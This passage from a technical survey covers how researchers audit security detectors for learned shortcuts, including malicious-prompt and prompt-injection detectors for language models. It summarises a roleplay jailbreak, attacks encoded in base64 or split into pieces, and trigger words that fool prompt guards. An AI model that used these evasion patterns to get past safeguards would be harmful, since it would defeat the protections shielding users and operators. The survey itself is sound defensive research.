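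Fidelity alone can also make a poor set of rules look good. An earlier extraction method, the baseline in both studies, sometimes produced rules that caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, which suggests that they accepted essentially every record. Such rules had a fidelity of 0.126 for the isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017, but 0.889 for the autoencoder on CIC-IoT, where the detector evidently flagged far fewer of the test records. It helps to compare any fidelity figure with the score of a surrogate that always gives the detector's most common verdict.

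On TON-IoT, most of the method's fidelity appears to come from exploring the boundary. Li and colleagues found a fidelity of 0.984 with both the clustering tree and exploration, 0.978 without the tree, and 0.065 with the tree and plain boxes but no exploration. Exploration matters much less on CIC-IDS2017, where the plain boxes reached 0.965, compared with 0.986 for the full method.

In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a separate test on an autoencoder, again giving the extraction tools only benign traffic. Trustee's trees agreed with the detector on 47% to 60% of records across three datasets. A related method from *Dissect Black Box* (2024), which also divides the data into segments and fits a boundary to each, agreed on 93% to 95%. These figures support the earlier comparison, although they too come from researchers proposing an alternative to the tools they tested.

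### Whether the rules exposed any artefacts

Li and colleagues reported no artefacts in their detectors. They explained examples of four attacks and concluded that the rules matched human understanding. One flood record broke the rule requiring packets above 101.68 bytes and connections longer than 12.61 seconds, because its packets averaged 57 bytes and it lasted about a thousandth of a second. Floods do often use small packets and short connections.

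This is weak evidence that the detectors were sound. The researchers supplied the "human understanding" themselves and acknowledge that it may be subjective. A plausible feature can also have an implausible threshold. Their rule for a scanning attack accepts a connection as normal only if it has more than 120 packets, but many harmless connections have fewer. Another rule in the set might accept those connections, but the study did not test the rules on a different network.

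*Ano2Rule* discusses shortcuts only through a hypothetical case in which a flood comes from one address and all normal traffic comes from others. An extracted rule would then mention the address, and an expert would notice. The paper's real examples are harder to interpret. The table lists a total of eight conditions for three of the four attacks, and in seven of them the attack's value equals the rule's limit to the last printed digit. The paper's explanation for one of these attacks, cross-site scripting, is that attackers inject malicious scripts into web pages, which does not explain why average packet size should matter.

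*Ano2Rule* also uses the rules to explain individual alarms. It scores each feature by how far its value lies outside the nearest limit and can suggest the smallest change that would bring a record inside a rule. An auditor could make the suggested change and run the detector again. If changing only a timestamp turns an alarm into a normal verdict, the detector is sensitive to the timestamp on that record.

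*DeepAID* (2021) had earlier reached a similarly reassuring conclusion with a local method, which explains an anomaly by comparing it with a normal reference record on a few important features. Its explanations of two anomalies flagged by Kitsune made sense to experts, so it concluded that the model had learned the expected rules, but two sensible explanations cannot establish that for a whole detector.

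None of these studies tested whether their rules would reveal a planted shortcut, so the absence of reported artefacts is weak evidence of how well the methods find them. Trustee has the better record so far, since Jacobs and colleagues used it to look for faults and checked their findings by altering the data. Rule extraction for anomaly detectors may find faults just as well, but nobody has tested it this way.

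### Using the rules as the detector

Fu and colleagues argue that researchers should avoid surrogates by using the rules themselves as the detector. In their system, IDSForge, a neural network learns a box of acceptable feature values around each benign connection. A compiler merges the boxes into rules, and an ordinary intrusion detection engine runs them and raises an alarm for any connection that matches no rule. Fidelity is 100% by definition, because there is no separate model to imitate. They report F1 scores between 98.79% and 99.89% on six datasets.

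This solves the problem that the VPN case exposed, because the conditions in the rules decide the verdict. The detector as a whole can still be hard to read. For CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge produced 15,850 rules, far more than an auditor could check one at a time. An auditor would have to summarise them, for example by counting how often each feature appears, and the summary could hide a shortcut that appears in only a few rules.

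Rules that describe a detector exactly can include a shortcut it has learned. IDSForge keeps a separate set of rules for each destination address, which is reasonable for protecting a known group of servers but makes the address part of the decision. If the staged attacks in a dataset mostly target particular machines, the address could help separate attacks from benign traffic for reasons unrelated to malice. Fu and colleagues trained and tested on parts of the same collections, so their scores cannot show whether this happened.

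## Examining learned features and layers inside a detector

A surrogate can match a detector's output on every record and still split on features that the detector never uses. An auditor with access to the detector's parameters can examine its coefficients, splits, neurons or layers directly.

Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning covers this approach in *Scope of Interpretability*, under the heading "Global Model Interpretability on a Modular Level". Molnar's reason for examining a model in parts is that people can easily understand a single feature weight but can't keep several hundred in mind at once. A later edition drops the heading, and its chapter *Methods Overview* divides the idea between simple models whose parts are readable even when the whole is too large to grasp, and methods built for one type of model, such as finding the images to which a neuron responds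 most strongly.

### Reading coefficients and splits

A linear detector computes

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The weight *w*ⱼ is the change in the score when feature *x*ⱼ rises by one and every other feature stays the same, but in real data the other features usually change too. In Molnar's example, a model that predicts house prices from size and number of rooms gives the number of rooms a negative weight, possibly because buyers prefer fewer, larger rooms among houses of equal size. Similarly, a traffic detector that uses both bytes and packets could give the packet count a negative weight even though attacks contain more packets than benign traffic.

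A split in a decision tree compares a feature with a threshold and affects only the records that reach it. Before treating a split on the start time as a serious shortcut, an auditor should check how many records reach it and whether the branches below it end in different verdicts.

### Grouping neuron activations

A neural network has no such readable parts. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, written *h*. An auditor can compare two inputs, *a* and *b*, by the distance between their activations:

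distance = √ Σ (*h*ₖ(*a*) − *h*ₖ(*b*))²

A clustering algorithm then groups inputs that are close together. If a cluster contains only files from one source, the layer has separated that source from the rest.

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied a detector that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a Windows program and represents each possible byte value by ten learned numbers. They clustered the byte values by these numbers and found that most were close together, which suggests that the network treats them as interchangeable. The outliers included the value that encodes a function call and those for several letters of the alphabet.

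Coull and Gardner then studied the 96 filters in the next layer, each of which looks for a pattern in eleven consecutive bytes. For each of 4,000 programs, they recorded which filters produced the 100 strongest activations and where in the file these occurred. They then examined the code and text that activated the filters in a separate set of six ransomware files. Many filters responded to instruction sequences or to the names of Windows functions. They also trained a version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Its most active filter responded only to padding between sections of the file. Padding does nothing when a program runs, and its content depends on the software that built the file, so this filter could be picking up an artefact.

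A strongly active filter may have little influence on the verdict, because later layers can give it a low weight. Coull and Gardner found that simple code patterns were important only in the lowest layers. The features important to the network as a whole were more like those that human experts choose, such as an invalid checksum or the presence of a certificate.

### Training a probe on a layer

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on one layer's activations to predict a chosen property, such as the dataset a file came from. The usual form is

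P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ))

If the probe predicts the source well, that layer contains information about the source. The detector may still ignore that information, so a successful probe identifies only a possible shortcut, as does a high mutual information score.

Sometimes, though, the probe is itself the detector, so its coefficients directly determine the verdict. For example, some researchers detect malicious prompts by training a probe on a large language model's activations to label each prompt malicious or benign.

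### Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

Those coefficients are hard to read, because a single activation usually takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It computes

*z* = *s*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *s* is a function that sets most of its outputs to zero. Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h* while keeping few entries of *z* active. Each entry of *z* is a learned feature. The auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

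*When Benchmarks Lie* uses an autoencoder that turns the 4,096 activations at one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B into 131,072 learned features. On average, 47 of them are active for each token (a word or part of a word). The study trains a linear classifier on these features, so feature *j* contributes its weight times its activation, *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, to the score.

Its worked example is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safety rules. The prompt asks the model to play an unrestricted AI and explain how to synthesise energetic materials. The largest contribution, 9.84 × 1.62 = 15.9, comes from a feature labelled as toxic roleplay, and another feature in the top ten concerns chemicals and explosives. The study concludes that the classifier correctly identified several signs of an attack.

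Two problems make the list less conclusive. Three of the ten features have labels about foreign languages, encoding or garbled characters, although the prompt is in plain English. The ten contributions also add up to 59.7, while the final probability of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only about 2.2. The remaining features and the constant must therefore contribute about −57.5, and the list does not show which of them account for it.

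### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* combines 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which try to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The study merges two related datasets for testing, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 sources also predicts the label.

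The study trained probes on four language models and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every source appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out. The results below are AUC (also called AUROC).

| Language model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
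|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results for individual datasets varied much more. With Llama, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. With the smallest Qwen model, it detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

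The study trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the fall in AUC, but probably not the only one. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, and a detector may miss an unfamiliar attack without relying on any shortcut. The way the study calculated AUC may also contribute. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so the study pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Pooling can lower the AUC if some probes tend to give higher scores than others, even when each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which suggests that the probes' scores did differ in this way.

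### The retention score

The study then looked for individual learned features that depend on particular datasets. For feature *j*, let *w*ⱼ be its coefficient when the classifier trains on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset *i* is left out. The retention score is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Here is the calculation on invented coefficients for three datasets, A, B and C.

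| Feature responds to | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to ignore instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Email headers | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 / −1.5 = 0.20 |
| Mentions of passwords | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.8 = −0.25 |

The study counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5, a rule that would flag the email and password features. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients for each model, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

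The study uses "pure dataset shortcuts" for features that identify a source, such as the one for Enron's email formatting, and "context-dependent shortcuts" for features whose link with the label depends on the mix of datasets.

Suppose the password feature is active on 900 of 1,000 attacks in dataset A, 100 of 1,000 attacks in B, and 300 of 1,000 harmless prompts in C. Across all three datasets, it is active on 50% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts, so it looks like a sign of an attack. Without A, it is active on only 10% of attacks and still 30% of harmless prompts, so it looks like a sign of a harmless prompt.

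The study classed a shortcut as context-dependent if it was active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts met this cut-off. Eleven would have met a cut-off of 1.0, and only one would have met a cut-off of 2.0, so the data give little support for a sharp division between the two types.

### Why low retention does not prove a shortcut

Removing a dataset can shrink a feature's coefficient simply because related features take over some of its weight. Suppose features U, V and W all respond to requests to ignore earlier instructions, but in dataset A only U is active on them. In every other dataset, the three are always active together.

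| Feature | Coefficient with A | Coefficient without A |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| V | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| W | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With A in the training data, most of the weight goes to U. Without A, the three features are identical, and training divides the weight equally among them because the study's classifier penalises the squares of its coefficients. U's weight falls from 2.4 to 1.0, a retention of 0.42, which is low enough to count as a shortcut even though U detects a real sign of an attack in every dataset. When all three features are active, they contribute a total of 3.0 to the score with or without A.

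Low retention can also mean that only one dataset contains a certain attack. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, more than any other dataset. It also supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password attacks, so a feature that correctly recognised such attacks could lose its weight when Mosscap is left out. But every Mosscap prompt has an obvious artefact, the same fixed instructions containing the same password. A feature that relied on this artefact could lose its weight too, so the retention score does not show which kind of feature the detector learned.

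Leaving out one collection at a time can also fail to reveal a shortcut. If two benign collections have the same email formatting, leaving out either one keeps the other in the training data, so the shortcut's coefficient may hardly change.

There is some evidence that the retention score is useful for choosing which features to investigate. Features with high retention carried more information about the label (0.048 compared with 0.020) and were active more evenly across datasets. An auditor can make the score more reliable by adding up the coefficients of related features before calculating it, and by leaving out similarly formatted datasets as a group. It would also help to measure how much the coefficients change when the same number of randomly chosen prompts is removed.

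The study also proposes multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, which moves suspected shortcuts down the list of features that explain a verdict. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. An auditor looking for shortcuts should use the original list, because the adjusted one hides features that the detector used.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

*When Benchmarks Lie* tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

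| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Train so that a second classifier cannot identify the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
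| Set the 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. It did more harm than removing 16 random directions, which changed the result by an average of −0.02 points. The study concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about malice. Some overlap is expected because 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label.

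For Llama, the study also removed all 14 suspected shortcuts. The average AUC on datasets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. The study therefore does not claim that the shortcuts it identified cause the gap.

### Wording, trigger words and position

Other recent studies have changed the prompts to test whether malicious-prompt detectors rely on superficial cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven language models, using one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts at a time. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but fell to between 0% and 43.4% on two harmful collections not used in training.

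The zeros suggest that the probes had learned the wrong distinction. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones were mostly commands, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as malicious and commands as benign. Such a probe would fail on the unfamiliar harmful prompts, which were also mostly commands. However, these test sets contained only harmful prompts and the threshold was fixed, so a badly placed threshold could also explain part of the fall.

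Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, although GPT-4o may also have introduced a style of its own that the probes associated with harmless text. Three of the language models could recognise harm themselves, labelling at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

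Detectors other than probes also have this problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompt guards, which are separate classifiers that screen text before it reaches a language model. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each guard flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
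|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns show the trigger-word effect better than the first two, which use different prompts. The last two give much stronger evidence of a large effect for ProtectAI and PromptGuard 2 than for the other detectors. Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, and attribute increases of 40 to 50 percentage points to a single trigger word. But removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's false alarms by only about 11 points, so most of its increase must come from something else in the prompts.

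They also found that position strongly affects language models trained to resist prompt injection. One such version of Llama 3 refused 6% of harmless exam questions when they came first in a prompt and 90% when they came second. Before that training, it refused 0.5% and 4%.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) presents a dataset designed to avoid shortcuts based on position and vocabulary. Malicious and benign instructions each appear both inside and after a quoted document, and harmless prompts contain words such as "ignore" and "override". A rule that uses position alone classifies only 54.4% of the relevant prompts correctly.

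A detector trained on this dataset still scored 100% on a random split, but 75.5% when the test included three types of attack absent from training. Two of these types were attacks encoded in a format such as base64 and attacks split into pieces. Adding 24 examples of these two types to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining examples and the benign prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%.

The added examples also created a new shortcut, because all the encoded and split text in the training data was now malicious. On a separate test with new kinds of encoding, the detector's accuracy on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92% to 9.3%. Two published ProtectAI detectors had the same weakness, with accuracies of 8% and 12%. Testing only on attacks would have made the added examples look like a complete success. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) therefore measures false alarms on harmless security-related prompts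 as well as missed attacks.

### Shortcuts spread over many layers

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether a single layer is responsible for a shortcut in image classifiers. Tsoy and Konstantinov used three datasets and four kinds of network, and divided each network into six blocks of layers. They trained one version of each network on clean images and another on images with a planted shortcut, such as a watermark that matched the label.

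They then trained mixed networks, with some blocks learning from clean images and the rest from images with the shortcut. All the blocks trained together so that they could adapt to one another. Write E for the error rate on clean test images. The researchers measured two effects for each block:

- **Encoding**: E(all blocks trained with the shortcut) − E(this block trained on clean images, the others with the shortcut)
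- **Forgetting**: E(this block trained with the shortcut, the others on clean images) − E(all blocks trained on clean images)

Encoding measures how much a block increases the rest of the network's use of the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much useful information the block loses, even when the rest of the network trains on clean images.

In one experiment with ResNet-18, the watermark raised the error rate by 21 points, from 4.3% to 25.3%. Training only the fifth block on clean images removed 66% of that increase, more than for any other block. Training only the fifth block with the shortcut produced just 5.1% of the increase. Across all six blocks, the first kind of effect, called encoding, added up to about 144%, and the second, called forgetting, to about 11%. The blocks clearly interact, so testing each one separately can't determine how much it contributes to the shortcut.

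When Tsoy and Konstantinov changed blocks cumulatively, from the input onwards, they found that the networks generally encoded the shortcut in earlier blocks and forgot useful features in later ones. The last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in their main experiments. Which blocks encoded the shortcut depended on the shortcut and the network. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding when the shortcut was a watermark, and the fifth block accounted for 59% when it was a link between gender and hair colour.

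These results come only from images, but they suggest that testing a security detector one module at a time could miss a shortcut. If disabling a suspicious neuron or layer changes nothing, other parts may still carry the shortcut. An auditor should also test groups of layers, since their combined effect may differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects.

For prompt detection, Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three language models, and none exceeded 46% accuracy on an unfamiliar collection of harmful prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the share of Llama's top features that counted as shortcuts depended on which token the activations came from. It was about 30% at the end of the user's message and 46% a few tokens later, just before the model's reply.

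## Testing a suspected shortcut and repairing the detector

An auditor may suspect a shortcut after finding a high-ranking field, a strange branch in a surrogate tree, or a learned feature tied to one dataset. The auditor can test this suspicion in four ways, ordered from least to most effort: ask an expert how the feature relates to the attack, alter it in existing inputs, retrain the detector without it, and collect new data in which it no longer correlates with the label.

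### Asking an expert for a mechanism

The expert should check whether the correlation can be explained by what attackers do or by how the researchers collected the data. A shortcut is more likely if only the data collection explains it, and less likely if the attack itself produces the feature, as a flooding attack produces high traffic volume. But people can easily invent plausible explanations, so the audit should continue even after the expert finds one. Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest that detects Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The main feature in the decision tree they extracted from it was the largest packet in the server's replies, as an expert would expect. However, the recorded attacks had also kept their connections open between messages. The forest missed all 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the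 server's reply, although the packets were about as large as before.

### Altering the feature in existing inputs

If changing a field changes the detector's verdicts, the detector responds to that field on the inputs tested. If the verdicts stay the same, the detector may ignore the field, or it may find the same signal elsewhere in the input. The VPN detector's score stayed the same after three bytes were altered because the input contained other copies of the signal.

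An altered input may also be impossible in practice. A program whose header no longer matches its contents could get a new verdict only because it resembles nothing in the training data. Jacobs and colleagues therefore advise keeping altered data realistic enough that the detector ought to handle it. One way to do this is to copy a whole group of related values from a real record. For comparison, the auditor can also make an equally large change to a field that nobody suspects and count how many verdicts change.

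Changing some records can also affect how a detector scores others. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the packets of a recorded attack, the anomaly detector Kitsune gave unusually high scores to some harmless packets. They could not be sure why, but Kitsune computes its features over streams of packets, so altering some packets can change the feature values of others.

### Removing the feature and retraining

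Retraining shows how well a new model can do without the field, so it tests the data more than the original detector. If accuracy barely changes, the data contain substitutes for the field. Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly retrained nPrintML, which treats each bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature, while hiding its most prominent features. With only the TCP options left, its F1 score was still 0.990, down from 0.999. The dataset therefore offers many ways to predict the label, but this result does not show which bits the original model used.

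Roy and Minu removed groups of fields from their data on internet-connected devices and tested on separate recordings. For a boosted-tree model, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic changed as follows.

| Fields removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 88.36% |
| Host addresses | 88.07% |
| Host addresses, ports and protocol metadata | 92.58% |

The small change in the middle row does not show that addresses are safe to use. The test recordings came from the same laboratory, where one machine sent nearly all the attacks in most categories, so relying on that machine's address would not have lowered a detector's score. The rise in the last row suggests that ports and protocol fields hurt the model's performance on unfamiliar recordings. All four kinds of model improved, but the evidence is tentative because the standard deviation across the three runs was 6 to 8 points.

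A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because removing either a useful feature or a shortcut can cause it. In DNS beaconing, an infected computer contacts its controller through domain name lookups. The detector caught 27.78% of this attack before Roy and Minu removed the contextual fields, and none of it afterward. Those fields may have identified machines in the laboratory, or they may have provided legitimate information about the protocol.

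Retraining also introduces chance differences between models, so the auditor should train several models with the field and several without it.

### Collecting new data

To break the link between sender and label in the invented laboratory, the researchers would have to launch port scans from many machines and send ordinary traffic from M. If the detector does well on traffic that keeps the original link and badly on traffic that breaks it, it is relying on the sender or on something that always accompanies the sender. If it does equally well on both, it does not depend much on the sender, at least for the attacks in the new data.

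Data from a different network are less informative about any one feature because many things change at once. As in leave-one-dataset-out testing, a low score may only mean that the attacks differ from those in the training data. The Heartbleed test was better controlled because Jacobs and colleagues used the same attack tool as the original researchers but changed how the connection ended.

The mix of classes can also distort the comparison. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained small detectors on one industrial dataset and tested them on two others. Switching from equal numbers of attacks and benign records to the natural mix could reverse which network looked harder. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises false alarms on 5% of benign records has an F1 score of 0.92 if half the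 records are attacks, but 0.77 if a tenth are. Reporting the detection and false-alarm rates separately avoids this problem.

### Combining the results

| Expert's explanation | Altered inputs | Retraining without the feature | New data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the collection explains it | Verdicts change | Accuracy falls | Detector fails | A shortcut, and the other fields cannot fully replace it |
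| Only the collection explains it | Verdicts change | Accuracy barely changes | Detector fails | A shortcut with substitutes, which the auditor should find before choosing a repair |
| Only the collection explains it | Verdicts stay the same | Accuracy barely changes | Detector fails | Possibly a shortcut shared by several fields, so alter them together |
| Only the collection explains it | Verdicts stay the same | Either result | Detector works | No sign that this detector relies on it |
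| The attack cannot work without it | Verdicts change | Accuracy falls | Nobody can stage the attack without it | A useful feature |
| Attackers usually do it but could stop | Verdicts change | Accuracy falls | Detector fails | A habit, useful only while it lasts |

Suppose a malware detector trains on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign programs. Most of the benign programs came from a download portal whose installer leaves a stamp in each file, so 90% of the benign files have the stamp but only 2% of the malicious ones do. An expert confirms that the stamp has nothing to do with what a program does.

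The auditor takes 941 unstamped malicious test files that the detector catches. Adding the stamp makes 376 of them (40%) pass as benign, while adding an unrelated string of the same length makes only 9 pass. Running the files through the portal's own installer makes 569 pass (60%), so the installer must leave other traces that the detector uses.

For the last test, the auditor collects 500 new malicious files and 500 new benign ones and runs half of each group through the installer. The table compares the original detector with two retrained versions.

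| Detector | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new files | Malware caught, with installer | Malware caught, without installer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 74.5% | 38% | 96% |
| Retrained without the stamp | 94.4% | 78.0% | 48% | 95% |
| Retrained without any installer traces | 88.0% | 88.0% | 86% | 86% |

These results match the second row of the decision table, a shortcut with substitutes. Removing only the stamp lowers the original test score by 0.4 points. This small drop does not rule out a shortcut, because the retrained detector still misses half of the malware that has been through the installer. Removing all the traces lowers the original score by 6.8 points and gives the best result on the new files.

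### An audit of domain-name detectors

Malware on an infected computer often needs to contact its operator's server. If it always used the same domain name, defenders could block that name. Some malware therefore uses a domain generation algorithm, which produces many names for the infected computer to try in turn. The operator only has to register one of them. Most lookups fail, and defenders can search the failed lookups for names that look machine-generated.

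Drichel and Meyer (2023) audited a leading neural network for this task in *False Sense of Security* (a different work from Wang and colleagues' study of the same name). They used malicious names from 106 algorithms and harmless failed lookups from a month of traffic at a German university. In their reproduction, the network was 99.9% accurate.

They compared 20 explanation methods and chose five. For each class of names, they clustered the attributions and inspected the clusters by hand. This pointed to five biases, which they examined further using the training data and several experiments.

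| Bias | Pattern in the training data | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No malicious name was longer than 59 characters | Lengthened malicious names more often passed as benign from 69, 133 and 197 characters |
| Number of dots | An average of 7.12 in benign names and 1.08 in malicious ones | The same jumps, since valid names of those lengths need another dot |
| "www." prefix | At the start of 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones | Adding it made 434,916 of 585,907 detected names pass as benign |
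| Top-level domain, such as .com | 274 of them occurred only in benign names | With one malware family left out of training, the detector missed all of its .support names |
| Invalid or local names | 7.64% of benign names were invalid, but no malicious ones were | No separate test |

The prefix test is the strongest evidence. It changed the verdict on 74% of the names, and the test is realistic because whoever registers a domain can put any prefix before it. The length test is harder to interpret because the biggest effects came when the longer names also needed extra dots.

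The top-level domain probably explains why the detector missed some Mirai names. Mirai uses one algorithm with three top-level domains, and the detector caught all of the .online and .tech names. Without that comparison, the misses would not normally point to a particular feature, because leaving out a whole malware family removes more than its top-level domains. The detector seems to have caught the .tech names by luck, since they end in the same letters as .ch, which appeared in 2,063 malicious training names and only 51 benign ones.

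### Rebuilding the domain-name detector

Drichel and Meyer discarded invalid names and kept only the part of each name that someone has to register, such as "example" in www.example.com. They also used each registered part only once, so the detector could not score well by repeatedly recognising the university's own domain.

| Input | Accuracy | Malicious names caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
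| Original data | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
| Valid names, one per registered part | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| The same, without top-level domains | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, without subdomains | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

The fall from 99.9% to 89.1% has several causes. The first drop came from cleaner and more varied data, which made the test harder, and the later drops came from hiding parts of the name. Some of the hidden information was useful, because malware families do use some endings more than others. The rebuilt detector missed two families completely.

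Next, they trained a rebuilt detector on data from November 2017 or earlier and tested it on April 2019 traffic from a company's networks in Asia, Europe and the United States. The test data included about 311 million benign names. On average, the detector caught 85.7% of malicious names with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It caught every name from three of the four algorithms that were new since training, but only 14.84% from the fourth.

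This is good evidence that the rebuilt detector works outside the university. It doesn't establish how much the repair helped, because Drichel and Meyer don't report the original detector's score on the company's traffic. Even a 0.5% false alarm rate could mean about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the 1.2 million malicious names in the whole test. Drichel and Meyer therefore advise against acting on a single name. An infected computer usually tries many names, so a defender can wait for several alarms.

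To recover the missed families, they propose running the rebuilt detector alongside one that reads full names. If only the rebuilt detector raises an alarm, an attacker may be exploiting a shortcut. If only the full-name detector does, the name may come from a family that the rebuilt detector cannot recognise. They do not report a false alarm rate for the pair. If an alarm from either detector counts, that rate is at least as high as the higher of the two detectors' individual rates.

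### Two more biases in the repaired detector

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) searched automatically for malicious names that the rebuilt detector would accept. Many of those names contained hyphens, which were common in the university's traffic but rare in the malicious data. Others were unusually long. Simple changes based on these two patterns made 99.9% and 96.0% of malicious names pass as benign.

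The team then tried adversarial training, in which the detector also trains on correctly labeled inputs designed to fool it. The success rates of the two simple changes fell to 40.0% and 2.4%, although the training had included neither change. The detector also improved on ordinary traffic in the company's networks, where it caught 73.3% of malicious names at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, up from 69.0%. One of the stronger attacks still succeeded 96% of the time.

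Drichel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods alone are not enough to find and remove biases, but their evidence is incomplete. The 2023 explanations described the original detector, and neither study reports explaining the rebuilt one, so we don't know whether explanations would have exposed the hyphens. The earlier study had also warned that some length bias would remain. The two studies do show that a detector can lose several shortcuts and still have others that are easy to exploit.

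### Dropping or transforming fields

Dropping a field prevents the detector from reading it directly, but leaves any substitutes in place and may discard useful information. Developers of traffic classifiers often drop fields by convention. According to *Bias in the Shadows*, YaTC and NetMamba remove Ethernet headers and IP addresses, while netFound and TrafficFormer also remove or randomise fields such as sequence numbers, timestamps and server names. The paper argues that these choices rest on assumptions about which fields are shortcuts, and that those assumptions may not hold for a particular dataset.

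Transforming a field can keep its useful part, as when BiasSeeker replaces absolute timestamps with time differences, but a coarser version of a field can still be a shortcut. Hakim and colleagues replaced port numbers with four categories (none, well-known, registered and dynamic), which stopped their models from memorising individual ports. Their two best models still relied overwhelmingly on these categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the attack traffic used for training as in attack traffic from one of the new networks, and 435 times as common as in the other. This shortcut may not explain the whole failure on the second network, because that dataset had no TCP flags and the researchers filled the four flag features with zeros.

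### Rebalancing or recollecting the data

Rebalancing gives more weight to the examples that contradict the shortcut. In the invented malware case, the auditor could make each combination of stamp and label count for a quarter of the training data.

| Group | Files | Weight per file |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with stamp | 4,500 | 0.56 |
| Benign, without stamp | 500 | 5 |
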